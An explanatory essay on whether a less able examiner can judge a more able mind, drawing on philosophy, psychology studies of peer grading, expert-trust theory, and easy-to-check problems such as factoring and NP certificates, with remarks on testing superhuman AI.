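# Can a Less Intelligent Agent Judge the Intelligence of a More Intelligent One?

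## The question and the argument that an examiner must be the more able

A patient whose two doctors offer different diagnoses has to choose between them without medical training. A company director hiring an engineer faces the same difficulty, as do a parent choosing a mathematics tutor for a gifted child and people testing artificial intelligence (AI) systems that outperform them. An old claim holds that none of these people can succeed, because nobody can test or judge a mind more able than their own. Philosophers since Plato have stated versions of this claim, and so have programmers and science-fiction writers. It has lately returned in discussions of how to test a machine more intelligent than every human being.

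The examiner is the agent that sets or grades the test, and the examinee is the agent that takes it. An item is a single question or task. The answer key is the list of answers the examiner counts as right. The patient is an examiner without an answer key, and both examinees know more medicine than the patient does.

### What "more intelligent" means

A workable empirical definition of intelligence is success over a wide range of tasks. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) traces one statement of this definition to Masum and colleagues, who proposed in 2002 to rate agents by comparing them in pairs on tasks and games. The definition doesn't depend on what goes on inside the agent, so it applies to people and machines alike. Breadth matters because many AI systems beat people on particular benchmarks, the standard sets of questions that researchers use to compare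 systems, yet observers tend to treat them as specialists. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) concludes that a tester needs a wide range of problems, not just one benchmark or a group of similar ones.

Success over a range of tasks does not put agents in a single order. People fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for any machine, but they manage everyday conversation easily because their surroundings have prepared them for it. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) uses this contrast to argue that "human-level" does not refer to a definite quantity. The order can break down even within one domain. In *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, Burden (2024) imagines a version of Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, that defeats a world champion and then loses to an amateur, and asks whether it is good at chess.

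"A is more intelligent than B" can be read strictly or loosely. On the strict reading, A succeeds at every task B succeeds at, and at others too. On the loose reading, A succeeds at more of the tasks in some agreed range, though B may still do better at a few. Almost every real pair fits only the loose reading. For example, a doctor knows more medicine than a patient, but the patient may be the better accountant.

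### Four verdicts and two kinds of error

An examiner might want any of four verdicts:

- a minimum: this agent reaches at least level X;
- a ranking: agent A is abler than agent B;
- a measurement: this agent's ability is exactly so much;
- a maximum: this agent reaches no higher than level X.

A minimum, a ranking and a measurement call for different evidence. Success on items of level X is evidence that the examinee's ability is at least X, provided the examinee did not guess or see the answers beforehand. A ranking needs only a difference in scores. As Burden points out, a system that scores 80 percent is probably better than one that scores 50 percent, but if the items were trivially easy, neither system is any good. A measurement therefore requires the examiner to know how hard the items are. In Burden's example of an agent that finds its way through mazes, a measurement might be the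 size of the largest maze the agent can reliably solve.

A maximum is harder to establish, because the evidence for it is failure, which can have many causes. Burden observes that a dog scores nothing on a written intelligence test partly because it cannot read. Similarly, the patient who sees a doctor get a diagnosis wrong may not know whether the doctor lacked the skill or the laboratory mixed up the samples.

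Tests also have a ceiling, a level of ability above which they no longer separate examinees. Two examinees who both score 99 percent may differ greatly in ability if the items were too easy to show the difference. The examiner can still state a minimum level of ability for each but cannot rank them.

Whichever verdict the examiner wants, it usually depends on judging individual answers, and a judge can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance is passing a wrong answer, and a false rejection is failing a right one. A reliable judge must rarely make either error, since a judge who passes everything never makes a false rejection but is useless.

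Some simple algebra shows how the two errors affect a score. Let *a* be the share of wrong answers that the judge passes and *r* the share of right answers that the judge fails. If an examinee is right on a fraction *p* of the items, the judge passes this fraction of its answers:

*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*a* = *a* + *p*(1 − *a* − *r*)

The score rises with *p* as long as *a* + *r* is less than 1. When the sum equals 1, the judge passes right and wrong answers equally often and does no better than chance. Suppose a poor judge has *a* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.1. An examinee who is right 60 percent of the time scores 66 percent, and one who is right 90 percent of the time scores 84 percent. Both scores are inaccurate, but they rank the examinees correctly. This works only if the judge errs at the same rates with both examinees, which is a large assumption, since a more able examinee may also produce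 wrong answers that are harder to catch.

### The answer-key argument

The plainest argument against the less able examiner concerns marking.

1. To grade an item, an examiner must tell right answers from wrong ones.
2. An examiner can tell right answers from wrong ones only on items that it could have answered itself.
3. Items that the examiner could have answered do not separate agents above the examiner's level, because all those agents answer them correctly.
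4. Therefore no test that an examiner sets and grades can separate agents above its own level.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion has to reject a premise. Premises 1 and 2 imply that the examiner can use only items it could have answered, and premise 3 implies that those items can't distinguish between agents more able than the examiner.

In premise 2, "could have answered" has to mean before seeing the examinee's answer, and with the time and tools available for grading. Otherwise the premise is almost trivial, because anyone who has just read a good answer can repeat it.

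Premise 3 assumes a strict reading of "more able", on which the abler agent gets right everything the less able one does. Burden's imagined Deep Blue would not fit this reading. An amateur could test the program by playing against it, and it would fail where a steadier program of the same general strength would pass.

Even if an argument of this form were sound, an examiner could still establish minimums for an examinee's ability up to the examiner's own level, because an examinee who answers every item correctly has shown at least that level on items of that kind. The examiner could not establish a higher minimum, rank two agents who are both above its level, or establish any measurement or maximum above that level. A schoolteacher in this position could establish that a pupil knows everything the teacher knows, but not that the pupil knows more.

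*Measuring ASI*, an essay from February 2026, gives the modern form of the argument. It uses "ASI", or artificial superintelligence, to mean an AI far smarter than a human. The essay argues that because people test AI systems with questions whose answers people already know, such tests of a superintelligence must "cap out" at what humans know.

Recent experience with benchmarks supports this argument less than it seems to. AI models now beat the average person on so many benchmarks that some researchers, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), worry about running out of difficult tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists among the field's large open problems how to design general tests that do not saturate at human level and that need little or no human input. This shows that many existing tests have low ceilings, but premise 2 is only one possible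 reason. Another is that the questions leak into the material on which developers train the next models, in which case a high score shows very little. Also, when specialists wrote the questions, a model can beat the average person and still be well below the examiner.

*Measuring ASI* does not hold to premise 2 either. It proposes reversing the roles and having the AI write an exam for people. An AI would count as a superintelligence if it could produce questions that no human expert can answer, even with tools, together with answers that people can easily verify. But a person who verifies such an answer has graded a question that they could not have answered, so the proposal requires premise 2 to be false for at least some questions. If people can grade such questions when the AI writes the exam, it is unclear why they could never do so when they write it themselves.

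### The recognition version

A broader version of the claim, the recognition version, doesn't depend on a test. It holds that an agent can recognize in another mind only what it could have thought itself, so it misses superior thinking or mistakes it for something else. This version covers every kind of quality, not just the right and wrong answers in Premise 2, so it would apply to a conversation or a book as much as to an exam paper.

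Its oldest source is Plato's *Charmides*, which W. R. M. Lamb translated in 1927. Critias, one of the speakers, has defined the virtue of temperance as a "science of science", a knowledge of what knowledge is, which would let its owner find out who knows things and who only claims to. Socrates tests the definition on the case of a doctor. What marks medicine off from other sciences is its subject, health and disease. Anyone who wants to examine a doctor must therefore look at cases of health and disease, and ask whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in them. Nobody can pursue either question without the medical art. So only a doctor can tell a true doctor from a pretender, and the person who has nothing except the science of science cannot. (Earlier in the dialogue Critias passes Socrates off as a doctor. By this reasoning Critias could not have known that he was telling a lie.)

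Socrates requires a judge to know the subject but doesn't mention intelligence, so his claim is narrower than the one later drawn from it. Any competent doctor qualifies as a judge of other doctors, and Socrates doesn't suggest that an ordinary doctor would misjudge a great one. He says that craftsmen can usually recognise their fellows. He also considers only what the doctor says and does, not what happens to the patients. It isn't clear that he believes the conclusion, since he is drawing it from a definition he distrusts. A little later he allows that a person with the science of science might examine others more surely, at least on matters that this person has also learnt.

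The nineteenth-century German philosopher Arthur Schopenhauer applied this argument to intelligence. In *Counsels and Maxims*, he writes, in T. Bailey Saunders's translation, "No man can see over his own height," meaning that a person's own intelligence strictly determines how much of another's they can grasp. For a dull observer, he says, a gifted person's higher qualities no more exist than colours do for the blind, and only the gifted person's defects are visible. The errors Schopenhauer describes are therefore all false rejections of real ability. Plato's layman, who cannot tell the doctor from the impostor, can also make the opposite error and accept someone who lacks the ability.

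Taken literally, Schopenhauer's maxim conflicts with others in the same chapter. Three sections later he complains that people treat any display of intelligence in conversation as an insult, which they could not do without noticing it. In the next section he consoles the reader who sees a false opinion go unrefuted by promising that everyone will eventually understand what a clear head saw at once. Being slow or unwilling to acknowledge a better mind, as these people are, is a much weaker limitation than being blind to it, and it leaves room for a less able judge who is patient. His only support for either description is his own observation of social life.

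The programmer and entrepreneur Paul Graham applied the idea to programming languages in *Beating the Averages* (2001). He imagines a language called Blub, in the middle of a scale of power. A programmer who uses Blub can see that the languages below it are weaker, because they lack features he relies on. But he does not recognise that the languages above it are more powerful. He sees "merely weird languages", about as powerful as Blub with some odd additions. A user of a stronger language can see what Blub lacks in the same way. Graham concludes that only those who understand the most powerful language can see all the differences in power.

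In terms of the four verdicts, the Blub programmer can rank downwards but not upwards. Graham attributes this to habit, since people think in the language they use and so do not miss what it leaves out. He gives himself as an example. At school he wrote programs in a version of Basic that lacked recursion (the device by which a procedure calls itself), and he never missed it. This handicap is a lack of familiarity, which learning can cure. The same essay also describes judges whom the handicap did not affect. The customers of Graham's company neither knew nor cared that its software was written in Lisp, the language he ranks highest, but they noticed that it worked very well, and more and more of them signed up.

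Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a more cautious version of the argument in *The Level Above Mine* (2008), saying that one cannot discriminate between levels *too far* above one's own. His example is someone who earnestly told him that he was very bright and ought to go to college. By Yudkowsky's account, the speaker was right to place him above the ordinary but had no idea how far above. Yudkowsky suggests that perhaps everything more than about one standard deviation (a common measure of spread around the average) above the observer starts to blur together. He immediately calls this figure a "wild guess", so repeating it as a finding gives it more authority than he did. Later in 2008, in *Above-Average AI Scientists*, he says more mildly that the grades above one's own are *hard* to distinguish.

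On this claim, an observer can see that other people are more intelligent than he is and still be unable to rank two of them against each other. Yudkowsky's own account includes exceptions even to that. He once asked an acquaintance, Marcello Herreshoff, whether he knew anyone who seemed substantially more intelligent by nature than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff named the mathematician John Conway, and as evidence began to describe a problem they had worked on together at a summer camp. Yudkowsky considered whether the evidence might mislead, since Conway had been working in a field he had mastered and might do less well in another, but he did not object that Herreshoff was unable to judge.

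None of these writers measured anything, but psychologists have tested how well people judge those who know more than they do.

### The prediction version

The remaining version is that anyone who could predict a smarter agent's moves would be as smart as that agent. It goes back to the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vinge's Law*, an article on Arbital, an online reference work that had many articles on AI, reproduces his recollection. Vinge had wanted to write about the first human being with artificially amplified intelligence. When he tried something of the kind, the editor John Campbell sent it back with a letter that began by telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write this story. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. Yudkowsky later turned this into a rule, which he named Vinge's Law: characters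 cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

The corresponding statement about real agents is Vinge's Principle, that you cannot exactly predict the actions of agents smarter than you. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* argues for it with the example of Deep Blue. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could make those moves yourself and play as well as it does. You do not play that well, so you cannot predict its moves. Deep Blue's programmers also gave up the ability to foresee its moves when they built a program that played better than they did. Arbital notes one exception. In a domain so simple and closed that people already know the best play, such as noughts and crosses, they can predict even a smarter agent's moves.

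The reasoning is good within its limits, and it is the best supported of the three versions. But its conclusion is about predicting exact actions, which an examiner doesn't need to do, because the examiner sees the answer before judging it. Extending the argument from Deep Blue to grading would require the further premise that nobody can judge an action they could not have foreseen, which is the recognition version again. Arbital rejects any such extension and expressly denies that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* even turns the principle into a condition on sound design. An agent that builds a more capable successor has to decide whether to approve the successor's design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

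Novelists can get around the law, within limits. An author can plant in early chapters what a character will need to solve a problem, so that the character appears to find it on the spot. The writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. An author who built the puzzle knows its solution without having to discover it, and an examiner can arrange to know the answers in the same way.

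### Which premise each objection denies

Most objections to the answer-key argument deny premise 2, that an examiner can grade only what it could have answered. Computer scientists point to verification asymmetry, the difference in effort between checking an answer and finding it. Factoring a large number is the standard case. Sometimes the examinee can also supply a certificate, which is extra information, such as a mathematical proof, that lets someone confirm an answer without finding it themselves. In *Artificiality's First Exam*, Hernández-Orallo (2026) rejects premise 2 outright, starting from the claim that we can all conceive and verify questions that we cannot solve. He then builds a test in which the examiner is weaker than the examinee but knows the planted answers because it built the items from them. Psychologists' studies of human judges also bear on premise 2 and on the recognition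 version, since both are in part claims about what people can do. Premise 2 is easier to defend for tasks where checking an answer takes nearly as much work as producing it.

Some methods challenge premise 1, that grading requires telling right answers from wrong, by comparing examinees without an answer key, for instance by letting them compete. Forecasting who will win such a contest is also the usual reply to the prediction version of the argument. Item response theory, a related statistical model, estimates item difficulty and examinee ability together from which examinees solved which items. Someone must still mark the answers, but the examiner doesn't need to know in advance how hard the items are, which was the obstacle to measurement.

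Doubts about premise 3 concern its assumption that all agents can be ranked on a single scale of ability. They lead to a wider question about what a score on any test, however well marked, reveals about intelligence. A maximum score is the result most open to doubt. The answers matter in practice for scalable oversight, which covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully assess unaided. If premise 2 held for every task, no such method could rely on people checking the work.

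## How well people judge those who know more than they do

The recognition version holds that people can recognise in others only what they could have thought themselves. If so, students who do badly on a test should be unable to tell good papers from bad ones. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, the psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) tested something very close to this at Cornell University. They are best known for finding that people with little skill in a subject tend to overrate themselves in it, but the third of their four studies also looked at how people assess each other.

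### Marking better papers than one's own

Kruger and Dunning gave 84 undergraduates a 20-item grammar test. Each item was a sentence with an underlined part, which students could keep or replace with one of four rewordings. Four to six weeks later, 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top quarter returned to the laboratory. Each received five tests completed by other students, chosen to match the average and spread of the whole group's scores, and estimated how many items were right on each test.

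Kruger and Dunning correlated each grader's five estimates with the five true scores. (A correlation of 1 means that two sets of numbers rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means that they don't tend to rise or fall together.) The average correlation was .66 for the high scorers and .37 for the low scorers. Over the five papers, the high scorers were off by an average total of 9.2 items, or just under two per paper, and the low scorers by 17.4, or about three and a half per paper.

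The low scorers were clearly worse judges, but their marks still tended to rise with the true scores, even though they had averaged only 9.2 right answers against the class's 13.3 and most of the papers they marked were better than their own. On a strict reading of the recognition version, that correlation should have been near zero. But the groups were small, and the difference between them barely reached the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the exact figures don't deserve much weight.

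Seeing better work did not make the low scorers judge themselves more accurately. Before the grading, they thought they had done better than about 61 percent of their fellow students. Afterwards they said 65 percent, a rise too small to be statistically reliable. The true figure was 10 percent. The high scorers raised their estimate from 70 to 80 percent, closer to the true 89. Their estimates of how many items they had answered correctly hardly changed, so Kruger and Dunning concluded that these students had misjudged the others, assuming that everyone else found the test as easy as they did.

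An examiner who disagrees with a more capable examinee has to decide which of them is wrong. The low scorers repeatedly disagreed with better papers, and apparently assumed that the papers were wrong.

### Why a perfect paper looks average

Dunning's later work concentrated on the difficulty of judging top performers, which he calls the Cassandra quandary, after the prophet in Greek myth whose true warnings nobody believed. In SmartPlanet's interview *Q&A*, he describes experiments in which students took a test of logical reasoning and estimated the scores of other students' papers, which ranged from terrible to perfect. Everybody could spot the weak paper, with perhaps 4 right answers out of 20, but they disagreed about who was best, and their estimates for the perfect paper averaged only 12 or 13. An offer of up to $50 for correct estimates made them no more accurate, so they probably weren't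 just being careless.

Dunning's explanation is that people grade others' answers against their own and mark any that differ as wrong.

Some arithmetic shows how much this would explain. Suppose each item has five choices, as the grammar items did, and the judge passes an answer whenever it matches his own. The judge is right on a fraction *q* of the items and the examinee on a fraction *p*. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent and fall evenly on the four wrong choices. Their answers match when both are right, or when both make the same mistake, so the judge passes this fraction of the answers:

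*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)/4

For a perfect paper, *p* is 1 and the formula reduces to *q*, so the judge gives the paper his own score. If he got 13 out of 20, he gives it 13. For a paper with 4 right out of 20, *p* is 0.2 and the formula gives 0.2 for any *q*. Even a judge who only guesses marks that paper correctly on average, because his answers match anyone's about one time in five. A faulty answer key is therefore enough to produce Dunning's lopsided result, without any special inability to recognize genius.

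On the same assumptions, the mark a judge gives rises with *p* as long as he does better than guessing. A judge who got 13 right would, on average, give 10.75 to a paper with 16 right answers and 13 to a perfect one. He would badly underrate both but rank them correctly, even though both are better than his own.

Real mistakes are not independent, though, because many people choose the same tempting wrong answers. In the extreme case, the judge gives 20 out of 20 to a paper with exactly his own mistakes and 13 to a perfect paper. Luck can also affect scores a lot on a 20-item test. Either shared mistakes or luck could explain why Dunning's judges failed to agree on the best papers.

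Asking more judges doesn't necessarily help. Dunning (2015), in *On Identifying Human Capital*, warns that organisations can go wrong by relying on the wisdom of crowds, because too few people may recognise the best idea. If most judges believe the same wrong answer, a majority vote will favour it.

### The statistical criticism

The self-assessment finding, now called the Dunning-Kruger effect, has drawn much statistical criticism. Fortune (2023) explains the main objection using the logic test from the 1999 paper. Students in the bottom quarter thought they had beaten 62 percent of the test-takers, and those in the top quarter thought 68 percent. By definition, the bottom quarter beat only 12.5 percent on average, so they seem to overrate themselves by 49.5 points. But the two groups' guesses are almost the same. If all the students had guessed 65 percent, with no idea of their own ability,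 the bottom quarter would have appeared to overrate itself by 52.5 points and the top quarter to underrate itself by 22.5. That roughly matches the published pattern, but it would not show that unskilled people have less insight into their ability than anyone else. Greenberg and Cobeta (2024), in *Study Report*, give figures that are nearly as flat, with the lowest quarter placing itself at the 63rd percentile and the highest at the 70th.

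*The Dunning-Kruger Effect is Autocorrelation* claims that the effect comes from comparing a quantity with itself. A person's overestimate is their guess minus their score, so plotting overestimates against scores puts the score on both axes, and the line will slope downwards even if the guesses are random. Aronson, writing in the medical journal *BMJ*, says that only about 5 percent of people are really "unskilled and unaware of it".

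These objections don't apply to the grading results, which correlate a judge's marks with other people's scores. The judge's own score is used only to sort judges into two groups, and sorting errors would make the groups look more alike. A better objection is that the result was almost inevitable, because the students were marking the same test they had taken, and the low scorers were by definition the ones who didn't know the answers.

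The Cassandra results are a little more open to a statistical objection. Nobody can overestimate a perfect score, so every error pulls the average estimate down, and unsure judges tend to guess near the middle. But judges who guessed near the middle would also have rated the worst paper too high, and according to Dunning they rated it about right.

### Whether intelligence makes a better judge

Studies that measure the judge's general intelligence find a smaller effect than the grammar test, which measures one skill. Murphy and Hall (2010), in *Intelligence and interpersonal sensitivity*, combined 38 samples totaling 2,988 participants, who had judged strangers from photographs or recordings. The average correlation between a judge's intelligence and accuracy was .19, so intelligence accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in accuracy.

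In most of these studies, people judged what somebody was feeling or meant to convey. Murphy and Hall give no separate figure for judging intelligence. The closest of their studies is Borman's from 1979, in which 146 people judged how well others did their jobs. It found a correlation of .31.

Schade (2022), in *When More is not Better*, studied interview ratings by 146 South African managers and found that accuracy rose steadily with the manager's intelligence. Schade had looked for a moderate level of intelligence above which judgement stops improving, but did not find one. The earlier studies that Schade reviews are less consistent. Several found no relation between intelligence and accuracy, and in one, by Smither and Reilly in 1987, the most intelligent raters were less accurate than the moderately intelligent ones.

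Even a strong correlation between judges' ability and their accuracy would show only that abler judges do better overall. It would not settle the recognition version, the claim that a judge does worse the more the other person's ability exceeds his own. To test that, a researcher would need to compare each judge's errors about people abler than him with his errors about people less able. Dunning's experiments come closer to this than any of the intelligence studies.

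Sometimes there is too little evidence for anyone to judge intelligence accurately. *Intelligence is an illusion* describes an experiment in which 161 students at Oregon State University each rated the intelligence of six others after a five-minute meeting. All the students later took three intelligence tests. The ratings correlated with the results at .12, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The students might have judged more accurately if they had seen samples of each other's reasoning.

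### The novice and the two experts

A judge who can't assess the work may still be able to assess the person who did it. The philosopher Alvin Goldman considered how in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001). In what he calls the novice/2-expert problem, two apparent experts contradict each other, and a novice has to decide which of them to believe without first becoming an expert. The patient with two diagnoses is in this position. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that the novice might use:

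- the arguments that each expert gives, including replies to the other;
- the agreement of further experts with one side;
- appraisals of the two by other experts, including the appraisals behind diplomas and licences;
- signs of interest or bias;
- each expert's track record.

Ways of judging experts differ greatly in how much expertise they require. To assess two doctors' arguments directly, a patient would have to know whether their premises are true, and most premises in a medical argument are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only experts can check them. The patient can still notice that one doctor has answered every objection while the other keeps ignoring them. Goldman counts this as indirect evidence of who knows more. It's risky evidence, because a quick and fluent speaker may just be better at debating.

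Anyone can count how many doctors support each diagnosis, but it is harder to know what the count is worth. Suppose doctor X believes diagnosis *H*, and doctor Y agrees. Y's agreement adds support only if Y would be more likely to agree when *H* is true than when it is false:

P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, and *H* is true) > P(Y agrees | X believes *H*, and *H* is false)

If Y repeats whatever X says, the probability that Y agrees with X is 1 whether X is right or wrong, so Y's vote adds nothing, and neither would the votes of a thousand more followers like Y. For his vote to add something, Y must have some ability of his own to catch X's mistakes, though he doesn't have to work in complete isolation from X. A patient may be able to find out that Y was X's student, but it's much harder to find out whether Y checked the reasoning.

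A patient can read a doctor's diploma without medical knowledge, but to trust it, the patient needs a reason to think that the medical school can tell good doctors from bad ones. If the only reason is that other doctors respect the school, the patient faces much the same problem in deciding whether to trust those doctors.

Outsiders can judge an expert's bias more easily than their expertise. Nobody needs to understand surgery to see why a surgeon who earns a fee for each operation might recommend one. But when two experts disagree, evidence of bias mostly lowers trust in one without showing that the other is right. It doesn't help when both are honest, or when a whole profession has the same interest.

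A novice can use a track record to judge an expert without having any expertise himself. In Goldman's example, an astronomer predicts an eclipse. The novice can't check the calculation, but when the day comes, he can look at the sky. Anybody can then assess a statement that only an expert could assess beforehand. Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. They are also a counterexample to premise 2 of the answer-key argument, since the person looking at the sky could not have predicted the eclipse himself. Socrates left out this kind of evidence in the *Charmides*.

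### Looking up and looking down

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans are more pessimistic about assessing the work itself. In *Rethinking Expertise* (2007), they hold that people can reliably judge only those who know less than they do, not those who know about as much or more. Someone judging a more knowledgeable person lacks the knowledge to see what he is missing, and may not realise that he is missing anything.

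Kruger and Dunning's graders fit this claim fairly well. The high scorers, who were mostly grading people less able than themselves, judged much better than the low scorers, who were mostly grading people more able than themselves. But the low scorers still did better than chance, and Collins and Evans do not say how accurate a judgement has to be to count as reliable. A judge whose marks correlate with ability at .37 may be very useful to an employer choosing between hundreds of applicants, but is much less useful to a patient who needs a single correct diagnosis.

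A test of Collins suggests that people can also misjudge those who know less than they do. He had spent years among physicists who study gravitational waves, learning to talk about their subject without doing any of the physics. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same technical questions in writing, and nine researchers in the field tried to tell which of them was the physicist. Seven couldn't decide, and the other two chose Collins. His answers were good, so the judges had not misread them, but they couldn't tell from written answers alone whether the writer could design a detector.

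Collins and Evans accept that laypeople can judge experts by credentials, track record and experience. They prefer experience, because credentials miss people who learnt their skill through practice. But they deny that an outsider can reliably judge the technical content.

### Where outsiders can see success

A track record is useful to a novice only if the novice can tell a success from a failure. In some domains this is easy, as when people who know no engineering can see that a bridge is still standing. *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (2020), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, examines domains where novices can't tell. Nguyen calls a domain a cognitive island if only an expert can evaluate another expert in it. Such a domain has no test that novices can use, and no connection to another domain that has one. Nguyen's main candidates are morality and art.

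Choosing a surgeon is similar to the bridge example. A patient who could not follow an operation can still find out how many of the surgeon's patients died, though the figures need careful reading. For example, surgeon A might operate on 90 routine patients and 10 high-risk ones, and lose on average 1 percent of the routine patients and 10 percent of the high-risk ones, or about 2 patients in 100. Surgeon B might operate on 20 routine patients and 80 high-risk ones, and lose 0.5 percent and 8 percent, or 6.5 patients in 100. B is the better surgeon for both kinds of patient but has more than three times as many deaths, because B operates on more high-risk patients.

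To correct for this, someone with medical knowledge has to identify the high-risk patients, but that person doesn't need the skill of A or B and doesn't have to be the patient. New York State has published risk-adjusted death rates for individual heart surgeons since the early 1990s. The patient relies on the state's statisticians, who rely on records of whether each surgical patient lived, a result nobody disputes.

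Suppose a woman is deciding whether to move her frail father into a nursing home when he wants to stay in his own house. One adviser tells her that his safety comes first, and another that his wishes do. She moves him, and he stops falling but is miserable. To judge whether the advice turned out well, she has to weigh his safety against his wishes, which is the question she wanted help with. Asking the adviser's earlier clients wouldn't settle it, because they would have had to make the same kind of judgement.

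Some of Goldman's other evidence is still useful here. If the first adviser owns the nursing home, she has a reason to discount what he says, and she can look up how often old people fall at home to see whether he is right about it. Checks like these can rule out a dishonest or careless adviser, but she can't use them to determine which of two honest and careful ones is wiser.

Nguyen rejects the extreme view that people on a cognitive island can never find an expert. He worries instead about a trap he calls a runaway echo chamber. Somebody with poor moral judgement picks an adviser whose judgement is poor in the same way, learns from that adviser, and then uses even worse judgement to choose the next one. The student who gave full marks to a logic test that repeated his own mistakes made the same error, but that test had an answer key that could expose it.

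Even the standard examples of unrecognised genius in the arts are open to this doubt. Dunning told SmartPlanet that his favourite is the film *Vertigo*, which flopped on release with mixed reviews and came first in the British Film Institute's poll about fifty years later. He believes that the early audiences missed the film's quality. He may well be right, but the poll is also a set of opinions, so it can't show, independently of anyone's taste, that the later judges saw better than the earlier ones.

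The recognition version is therefore strongest on cognitive islands, where an outsider has little except direct appraisal to go on, but it is false as a claim about all judgement. People do underrate work that is better than their own, and errors they share with an examinee can mislead them badly. Still, the weakest graders at Cornell had some success in telling better papers from worse ones, and a patient can choose a surgeon without being able to assess surgical technique. The Cornell students were judging their classmates, and a much wider gap in ability would probably make direct appraisal harder. It would not make it harder to check whether an eclipse happened when an astronomer predicted it would.

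## Answers that are easy to check and hard to find

A novice who tests an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse has to wait for the eclipse, but people can check some other answers at once, even if they could never have found them. One such answer is enough to refute premise 2 of the answer-key argument, that an examiner can grade only what it could have answered.

### Factoring

Suppose the item asks for two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051. The simplest method, trial division, is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. (A prime is a whole number above 1 that is divisible only by 1 and itself.) The first prime that divides it exactly is 83, the 23rd prime, so the search takes 23 divisions. An examiner can check the answer 83 × 97 with one multiplication.

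A quicker examinee might notice that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7). The examiner can check the factors by multiplying them, without knowing this trick.

Most examiners could have factored 8,051 themselves in a few minutes, though, so larger numbers make better counterexamples. The encryption system RSA uses numbers that are the product of two large secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. Under current practice, these numbers have at least 2,048 bits, or about 617 decimal digits. Multiplying two 309-digit factors by long multiplication takes about 95,000 single-digit multiplications, which a patient person could do on paper in a few weeks and a computer does almost instantly. Nobody has published a practical way to find the factors.

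The record as of September 2026 is a much smaller number, RSA-260, which has 260 decimal digits (862 bits). On 3 September Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, posted a 130-digit number online with the note "divides RSA-260". Anyone could confirm this with one division, as Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* pointed out. It was unclear how Lu had found the number. He claimed, perhaps as a joke, to have used paper and pencil. Scientific American presumed that he had tried primes at random, but that could not have worked, because there are about 3 × 10¹²⁷ primes of that length.

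Lu published his method six days later. According to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026), he had run a known algorithm, the general number field sieve, for the equivalent of about 4,900 days on a single graphics processor, at a cost of roughly $414,000. The factor was just as certain before he published, when nobody else knew how he had found it.

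Cook prints both factors of RSA-260 in *New RSA number factored*. They end in 581 and 379, and 581 × 379 is 220,199, so their product must end in 199, as RSA-260 does. A reader can check this without a computer, but a wrong answer could pass by luck, and only the full multiplication confirms the factors. Cook estimates that a 2,048-bit number would take about ten billion times as much effort to factor. At Lu's prices, that would cost about $4 × 10¹⁵, more than thirty times what the world economy produces in a year. The estimate assumes that nobody finds a much better algorithm or builds a large enough quantum computer.

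A correct factorization shows that the examinee can at least factor numbers of that size, or got the factors from someone who can, but the absence of one does not show that the examinee can't. In November 2026 rumours spread that an AI company had found a fast way to factor, or had even broken 2,048-bit RSA. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (2026) traces them to a blog comment and some social-media posts, and reports that the research paper people had been dreading did not concern RSA. A company with such a method could prove it, without revealing the method, by posting the factors of a number that nobody else had managed to factor. No company has done so, but that does not show that none of them can.

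### An examinee who may not exist

People who take the drug dimethyltryptamine (DMT) often report meeting intelligent beings. In *A Methodology for Studying Various Interpretations of the N,N-dimethyltryptamine-Induced Alternate Reality*, Rodriguez (2007) notes that many of them believe the place where they met these beings continues to exist when they are not there. *Break Out of the Simulation Day* credits Rodriguez with a test in which people ask the beings to factor a large number. Scott Alexander later popularized the idea in his short story *Universal Love, Said the Cactus Person*.

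The problem has to be too hard for the drug user to solve alone. A number such as 12,233 would be useless, because six divisions are enough to show that it equals 13 × 941. A 130-digit factor would be hard to remember afterwards. But the number only has to be too hard for one person to factor without a computer, so the product of two ten-digit primes would do. Someone else could generate it by computer and keep the factors hidden. The user would have to remember only one ten-digit factor, which could take over 400 million steps to find by trial division.

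Correct digits would show that something had done a calculation the user could not knowingly do. It might still have been the user's own brain, working in a way nobody has seen before, so the test can show that an ability exists but not whose it is. Wrong digits would show even less, since the beings might be real but bad at arithmetic or uninterested in it.

### Certificates and NP

Factoring belongs to a large family of problems whose answers are easy to check. The Register's *Comp sci world shock* (2017) quotes an example from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Four hundred students want rooms in a dormitory that has space for a hundred, and the dean has a list of pairs who must not both get in. There are about 2 × 10⁹⁶ ways to choose a hundred students from four hundred, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Yet to check a proposed hundred, the dean only has to compare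 the 4,950 pairs among them with the list.

The proposed hundred is a certificate. It lets the housing officer confirm that the answer to "Is there an acceptable choice?" is yes. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every yes has a certificate that can be checked quickly, meaning that the certificate's length and the number of steps needed to check it grow no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can *solve* with the same kind of limit on the number of steps. Every problem in P is also in NP, because an examiner who can solve a problem quickly can check an answer by solving it.

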